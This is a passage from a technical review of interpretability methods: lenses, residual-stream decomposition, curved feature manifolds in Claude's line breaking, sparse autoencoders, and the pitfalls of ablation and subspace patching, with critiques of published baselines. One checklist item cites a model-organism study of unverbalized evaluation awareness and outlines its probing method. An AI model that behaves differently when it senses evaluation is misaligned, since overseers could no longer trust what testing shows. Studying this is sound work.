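2. Fit the lens to the checkpoint under study. *U-Space* (2026) describes the averaged Jacobian as specific to one checkpoint. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on its fine-tuned version Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself, but this doesn't establish the same for Jacobian lenses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reused a lens fitted to a base model on its later versions, and sensibly treats the readouts as descriptions, not as causal evidence.
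3. Leave out the first positions when fitting, then refit on different text. Top words that change between fits are noise.
4. Choose the layers, positions and words before looking at the readouts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this by taking its layers from the range reported for Claude and testing whether the total probability of fixed groups of words separates one behaviour from another.
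5. Compare the scores with those of the same tokens on unrelated text, and count how many different tokens ever come first.
6. Try the lens on questions that the model answers correctly and whose middle steps are known. Report how often it misses them as well as how often it finds them.
7. Before claiming that the model uses a concept, swap or remove it. Compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, and with a swap of the final answer at the same layers. (Such interventions have pitfalls of their own.)

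## Find subspaces and curved shapes, and test them by intervention

Lenses can miss information that a model uses, such as the line length that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks to break lines at the right column. To find how a model represents a variable like this, an analyst can compute its value from the text, average the residual stream states that share a value, and see how the averages move as the value changes. The analyst then alters the part of the state that varies with the value and checks whether the output changes to match.

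### Collect states and separate position from content

The first step is to save the states at one layer for many texts, along with each state's text, position and current token, leaving out the first position and any other attention sink. The number of states limits what one can find, since n centred states span at most n − 1 dimensions.

States differ because of their position as well as their text. Song and Zhong, who measured how strongly position shapes GPT-2's states, separate the two by splitting the state at position t of text c into four parts:

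h(c, t) = μ + p(t) + q(c) + r(c, t)

Here μ is the mean of all states, p(t) is the mean at position t minus μ, q(c) is the mean over text c minus μ, and r(c, t) is the remainder. Suppose one coordinate has the values 1 and 5 at the two positions of one text, and 3 and 11 at the same positions of another. Then μ is 5, the position parts are −3 and 3, the text parts are −2 and 2, and the remainders are 1, −1, −1 and 1. In trained models, Song and Zhong found that the position parts trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a few dimensions. The text parts cluster by topic and are nearly orthogonal to the position parts.

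The text part describes a passage as a whole, and the remainder contains most of the information about the current word. Subtracting only μ and p(t) is therefore best for questions about single words.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which the centred states vary most. It can be applied to the states themselves or to their averages for each label. Averaging suppresses variation unrelated to the label. PCA plots are easy to overinterpret. If the labels form a cycle and the similarity of two averages depends only on how far apart their labels are, the principal components are sine and cosine waves of the label. Plotting these components against each other produces circles and more complicated loops, whether or not the model uses those shapes.

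### Whether features have to be directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the stream, and the stronger the feature, the further the state extends along that direction. Linear probes and steering vectors rely on this. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes linear representation necessary. They assume that layers only add to the stream, that the value and output matrices of heads and the unembedding act linearly, that all positions share the same weights, and that the logits are a linear function of the final state.

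They call a feature f communicable if different contexts c can share its value and a linear reader W can recover it, so that some fixed weights φ satisfy

φᵀ W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

If w = Wᵀφ, the dot product w·h(c) depends only on the feature's value, so the vectors h(c) for two contexts with the same value can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. All of this reader's information about the feature therefore comes from the same direction in every context.

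The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition, which already assumes that a linear reader can recover the feature. Transformers also have nonlinear readers. Suppose a feature is present when exactly one of two coordinates is 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have it, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't. Both pairs average to (½, ½), so no dot product can separate them. Two MLP units with read vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can separate them if their nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with 0. Saurez and colleagues name attention scores as a possible exception and leave open when a feature needs one direction and when it needs several. Their fourth assumption also omits the final normalisation.

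In one experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the unembedding. The MLP reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20 percent. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe worked too. States read by a nonlinear component can therefore be linearly readable, but they don't have to be. This applies to the middle layers of an ordinary transformer, because MLPs read their states.

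A second, stronger theorem in the paper is that the state for a token such as "France" points along the direction of the France feature. This doesn't follow, because that state also contains everything else the model represents about the token, but it holds fairly often in practice. Saurez and colleagues used each head's outputs for class names to classify prompts such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best head in Llama 3 8B got 84 percent right for six kinds of animal and 52 percent for six emotions. The best head in the smallest GPT-2 got 25 and 17 percent, where guessing would get 17. Choosing the best of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads also inflates that model's scores.

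### A count that follows a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a list of token numbers, yet it has to count the characters on the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

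Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance in these averages, whereas a straight line would need one. A linear regression on the state after layer 1 can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, because it needs only one weighted sum of coordinates that rises with the count.

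A curve lets a linear reader respond most strongly at an intermediate count, such as 50. If the counts lay on a straight line, the reader's response could only rise or only fall with the count. On a circle, the dot product with the point for 50 is largest at 50. Giving every count its own dimension would also work, but would take 150 dimensions.

Using fewer dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Suppose positions lie on a circle, and the model stores a constant plus the sine and cosine of the angle and of twice the angle. With suitable weights, two positions an angle Δ apart have the cosine similarity

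(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

This falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises again to 0.2 at 180 degrees. In Haiku, as the gap between two counts grows, the cosine between their vectors goes from high to negative and then back to positive. Someone who looked at only a few of these cosines could easily mistake the pattern for a meaningful relation between particular counts.

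The curved shape also lets an attention score depend on the difference between two numbers. Suppose the current character count i lies at angle iθ on one circle and the line width w lies at angle wθ on another. A head can use W_QK to rotate one circle onto the other with an extra turn of mθ. Its score is then proportional to cos((w − i − m)θ), which is largest when m characters remain. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the score would contain their product instead of their difference. Gurnee and colleagues found several such heads with different offsets, which together estimate the remaining space precisely. The model stores this estimate and the length of the likely next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

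These results are compatible with the part of Saurez and colleagues' argument that requires only a fixed subspace, but they contradict the stronger idea that one direction per feature is enough.

### Sparse autoencoders and token names

Averaging by label requires knowing the label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without one. It computes many activations from a state h, keeps only the largest k, and rebuilds the state from them:

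z = TopK(ReLU(W h + b)), h̃ = D z + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the squared distance between h and h̃, and the columns of D are the feature directions. (Outlier coordinates can dominate this distance.)

Dictionaries describe curved features correctly but split them into pieces. Using a related kind of dictionary, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts two features are active, and interpolating between neighbours reproduces the curve closely. But an analyst who examined these features one at a time might not notice that they form a single quantity.

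An SAE feature also has no name at first, and analysts usually choose one from the texts that activate it most. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a term to the training loss that pulls each feature's direction towards its nearest token embedding, and the feature is named after that token. In the experiments, the dictionary has as many features as the vocabulary has tokens, and 32 features can be active at once.

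| Model and method | Variance explained | Recovery of next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary SAE | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2, VASAE | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2, directions fixed to token embeddings | −0.434 | −0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary SAE | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VASAE | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, directions fixed to token embeddings | −0.021 | 0.032 |

In the smallest GPT-2, 89 to 94 percent of VASAE's directions have a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token embedding in every layer except the last, where 69 percent do. None of the ordinary SAE's directions reach 0.8. In Llama 3.1 8B, which needed a stronger pull, the share was 93 percent in the first layer and lower in the middle layers, and there was little alignment with token embeddings in the last layer.

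The loss rewards this alignment, so a high share alone isn't evidence about the model. It is more informative that the alignment barely worsens reconstruction, but inactive directions could explain that. The share counts all 50,257 directions, including any that are rarely active, and those can move next to a token embedding with little effect on the reconstruction. Weighting each direction by its contribution to the reconstructions would show whether the directions that contribute most are aligned too.

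The failure of the fixed directions is also less clear than it looks. The fixed version lacks the constant b′ that the other two have, so it must build even the average state from token embeddings. Adding the constant would make the comparison fair.

Zhang and colleagues describe a token name as a starting point for inspecting a feature, not an explanation of it. They used only input embeddings as anchors, even in Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate output embeddings. The weak result in that model's last layer may mean that output embeddings would work better there.

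### Three phases across depth

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) use the tuned lens to locate predictive information rather than read it. They trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they found the subspace spanned by the directions in which the lens's correction changes the state most. They compared it with the next layer's subspace using the average cosine of the principal angles, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones.

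Similarity rises over roughly the first 20 percent of the layers, stays nearly level for 59 percent, and falls over the last 21 percent. In deeper models, most of the extra layers are in the middle phase. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the first phase produces candidates for the next token, the second narrows them down, and the third represents the selected token in a form that W_U can decode. In the last phase, the vectors that layers add grow up to tenfold in length and concentrate on fewer directions, which is consistent with their explanation of that phase.

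The number of phases comes from the procedure, which splits the profile in the middle and looks for one bend in each half, so it returns three phases for any smooth hump. The lens's accuracy, by contrast, improves gradually throughout. The evidence for early candidates is also ambiguous. After the first layer, the lens's top token matches the model's final choice at about 20 to 33 percent of positions, but a lens could get some of these matches just by learning which tokens often follow the current one. Lombardo and colleagues did not change any states, and they describe their interpretation as correlational.

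### Variation around the predicted token

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) splits the stream into four parts, starting from the output vector of the token that the model predicts. The first part, P, is each state's component along that vector. After P is removed, the leading principal components of what remains, across a set of prompts, form D. The next ones form S, and everything else is F, which contains about 99 percent or more of the dimensions. The tests cover eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

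Averaged over depth, P's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation in the ten instruction-tuned models. At d = 4,096, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.016, which puts them about 0.9 degrees from perpendicular. The cosines of 87 and 84 degrees are 0.052 and 0.105, about three and seven times the chance value. Guda concludes that models keep most of their variation from interfering with the readout, but chance alone would typically put the angles even closer to 90 degrees.

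That comparison assumes each angle is measured against a single axis. If the angle is instead measured between a random direction and the whole subspace spanned by k axes, its cosine is typically √(k/d). Chance alone then gives 87 degrees for 11 axes and 84 degrees for 45. Guda gives neither a formula nor a chance level for the angle, so the averages don't show that models keep variation away from the readout.

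The evidence is clearer at the final layer, where the angle between the prediction direction and the main axes is about 73 degrees on a set of 224 short questions. At d = 4,096, a random direction would typically form that angle with a subspace of about 350 axes, but 224 states span at most 224. The prediction direction is therefore closer to the main axes than expected by chance, which makes sense because the prompts differ in their answers. A more direct measure would be the variance along the prediction direction divided by the average variance along all directions.

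The other findings need baselines too. D has a participation ratio of about 4 on the short questions, regardless of the model's width. But the set has only 14 questions, in 16 versions each, and 14 group averages span at most 13 dimensions whatever the model's size. On open-ended prompts, the ratio ranges from 6 to 23. Guda agrees that the prompts largely determine the ratio.

States are also more "folded" in D than in S, and more in S than in F, by a measure that divides the distance to a point's eighth-nearest neighbour by the average distance between points. For 224 points in an unstructured Gaussian cloud, this ratio is about 0.5 in 4 dimensions, 0.7 in 10 and 0.8 in 45, so the number of dimensions alone would produce the order D, S, F. The values for D in instruction-tuned models, 0.21 to 0.27, are lower than the cloud would give, probably because versions of the same question cluster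 together.

The most surprising claim is that F "anti-discriminates", meaning that prompts from the same group are less similar in F than prompts from different groups. Arithmetic can also produce this result. If D and S capture most of what distinguishes the group averages, F mainly contains each prompt's deviation from its own group's average. These deviations sum to zero within each group, so the average cosine between different prompts is −1/(m − 1) in a group of m prompts with equally long deviations, compared with about 0 between groups.

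| Prompt set | Prompts per group | Expected cosine within a group | Measured effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 16 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Story openings | 8 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Mixed languages, code and mathematics | 4 | −0.33 | 0.44 |

The last column gives the average size of the effect in the leading part of F. Guda attributes the increase in this average to the diversity of the prompts, but group size predicts the same order. Repeating the analysis with groups of equal size would distinguish between the two explanations.

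It is also unclear whether the predicted token matters to the decomposition. If its output vector is nearly orthogonal to the main axes, removing it hardly changes them, and D is close to what ordinary PCA would find. A decomposition by variance alone reproduced 80 percent of the folding gradient on the short questions but 46 percent on the most varied prompts, so the predicted token may add something on the varied prompts. Guda didn't try replacing its output vector with a random direction or another token's output vector, and acknowledges that this leaves the question open.

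### Change the state and watch the output

The part of the state inside a subspace can vary with a feature without affecting the output. Interventions test whether it affects the output by changing only that part. Let P now stand for the projection onto the subspace, h′ for the state from another run, and μ_c for the average state at value c of the variable.

| Intervention | New state |
|---|---|
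| Zero ablation | h − P h |
| Mean ablation | h − P(h − μ) |
| Patching | h + P(h′ − h) |
| Swapping averages | h + P(μ_new − μ_old) |

Mean ablation is usually safer than zero ablation. If a component is always near 10, setting it to 0 creates a state that later layers have never received. Setting it to its mean of about 10 removes only the information about how this state differs from others. Patching tests a more specific claim, because the experimenter predicts what the new output should be.

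Gurnee and colleagues tested the character count in both ways. When they zeroed the count subspace in an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Ablating an SAE feature or a principal component may also damage unrelated features that share its subspace, but the selective effect on line breaks is good evidence that this didn't happen here. In the second test, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the average state for that count with the averages for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent layers. Changing only the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

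They also compared the ablation with ablating a random subspace of the same dimension. This control is common but weak. In a model with d = 4,096, a random six-dimensional subspace holds on average 0.15 percent of a state's squared length, so deleting it moves the state by about 4 percent of its length. Deleting a subspace that holds 10 percent of the squared length moves the state by 32 percent. A fairer control adds a random vector with the same length as the change under test. An even stricter control adds the difference between two real states, rescaled to that length, because a random vector lies mostly in directions where states hardly vary.

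Guda intervened at about 70 percent of the model's depth, rotating the coordinates within one subspace at every generated token.

| Rotated subspace | First changed token, on average | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| D, 12 dimensions | 1.2 | 42% |
| S, 16 dimensions | 5.6 | 9% |
| Next components, 33 to 51 dimensions | 6.5 | 7% |
| Random, 12 dimensions | later than D and S | 1.5% |

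Guda interprets this as D framing the response and S affecting how it continues. But a random rotation moves a component by about 1.4 times its length, and the states vary more in D than in S, so rotating D may change the output sooner just because it moves the state further. Scaling both changes to the same length would test this.

The same problem affects a comparison between direction and length. Scrambling F's direction at an early layer changed the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats of KL divergence, while halving F's length changed it by 0.05. But scrambling moves F by about 1.4 times its length, and halving moves it by half its length. Small changes affect the KL divergence roughly in proportion to their square, so this alone could account for a factor of about 8 in the roughly 60-fold difference. F also makes up most of the state, so halving it mostly changes the state's overall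 length, which the next normalisation largely undoes.

An early ablation that has little effect doesn't show that the subspace is unimportant, because later layers can counteract the change. After a single early rotation, D's component pointed about 102 degrees away from its original direction. In the seven dense models, it was back within 2 degrees of that direction by the second-to-last layer. Later layers had reversed the change, outweighed it with new writes, or both.

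### States that no text would produce

Any intervention can create a state outside the range the model produces on real text. The model's later layers may then behave in ways unrelated to their usual function. Before trusting a result, the analyst should compare the new state's length and its coordinates along the main axes with those of ordinary states.

Curved features make this problem easy to miss. Suppose two counts lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. The point halfway between them is only 0.5 from the center, so it doesn't correspond to an ordinary state for any count. Gurnee and colleagues interpret distance from the origin in the count subspace as the model's confidence. If they're right, moving along a straight line lowers the model's confidence before it changes the count. Swapping averages avoids this by moving from one point on the curve to another. Researchers can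 also change the text instead of the state. Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that divert the counting heads' attention and disrupt the model's line breaks, which tests the mechanism on states that a real input produces.

### Whether patching a subspace can mislead

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) argue that patching a subspace can produce exactly the predicted output even when the model doesn't use that subspace for the feature being tested. Suppose a feature x gives the state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The model uses only the third coordinate for x, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second, which would affect it, is always 0.

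We can now patch the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1. The states differ by (2, 0, 2), whose projection onto that direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding this to (−1, 0, −1) gives (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to 1. The patch turned a difference in the first coordinate, which nothing reads, into a change in the second, which is normally 0. It still looks like a complete success, because the output matches the one for x = 1. Patching either of those two coordinates separately has no effect on the output.

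Methods that search for the subspace by gradient descent are most prone to this problem, because they select any subspace that changes the output as desired. Makelov and colleagues found such cases inside GPT-2's MLPs, both in a task about which person receives an object and in factual recall. An MLP has many dimensions where this can happen. In the smallest GPT-2, an MLP's 3,072 units write to 768 dimensions, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of unit activity have no effect on the stream. The stream itself has fewer such dimensions, because later components together read from nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching altogether. They also present a successful case, in which earlier work on the circuit had already located the feature.

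In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the original paper's definition. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The first objection is correct that an inactive part doesn't by itself discredit a direction. Suppose the state is (x, x) and later layers use only the second coordinate. The direction (1, 1) describes where the model stores x, and patching it works for the right reason, even though half of it has no effect. Unlike in the earlier example, the half that has an effect varies with x in ordinary runs. A coordinate may also be inactive on the test prompts but active on other texts. Fitting the subspace on one set of prompts and patching it on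 a different set tests the second objection directly.

The example suggests two further checks. The analyst can patch only the part of the direction that later weights read, and can confirm that this part varies with the feature when nothing is patched. Both checks require stating which axes define the projection, because a patch leaves everything orthogonal to the subspace unchanged, and stretching the axes changes which directions are orthogonal.

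Knowing what the model computes also helps in choosing a subspace. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.
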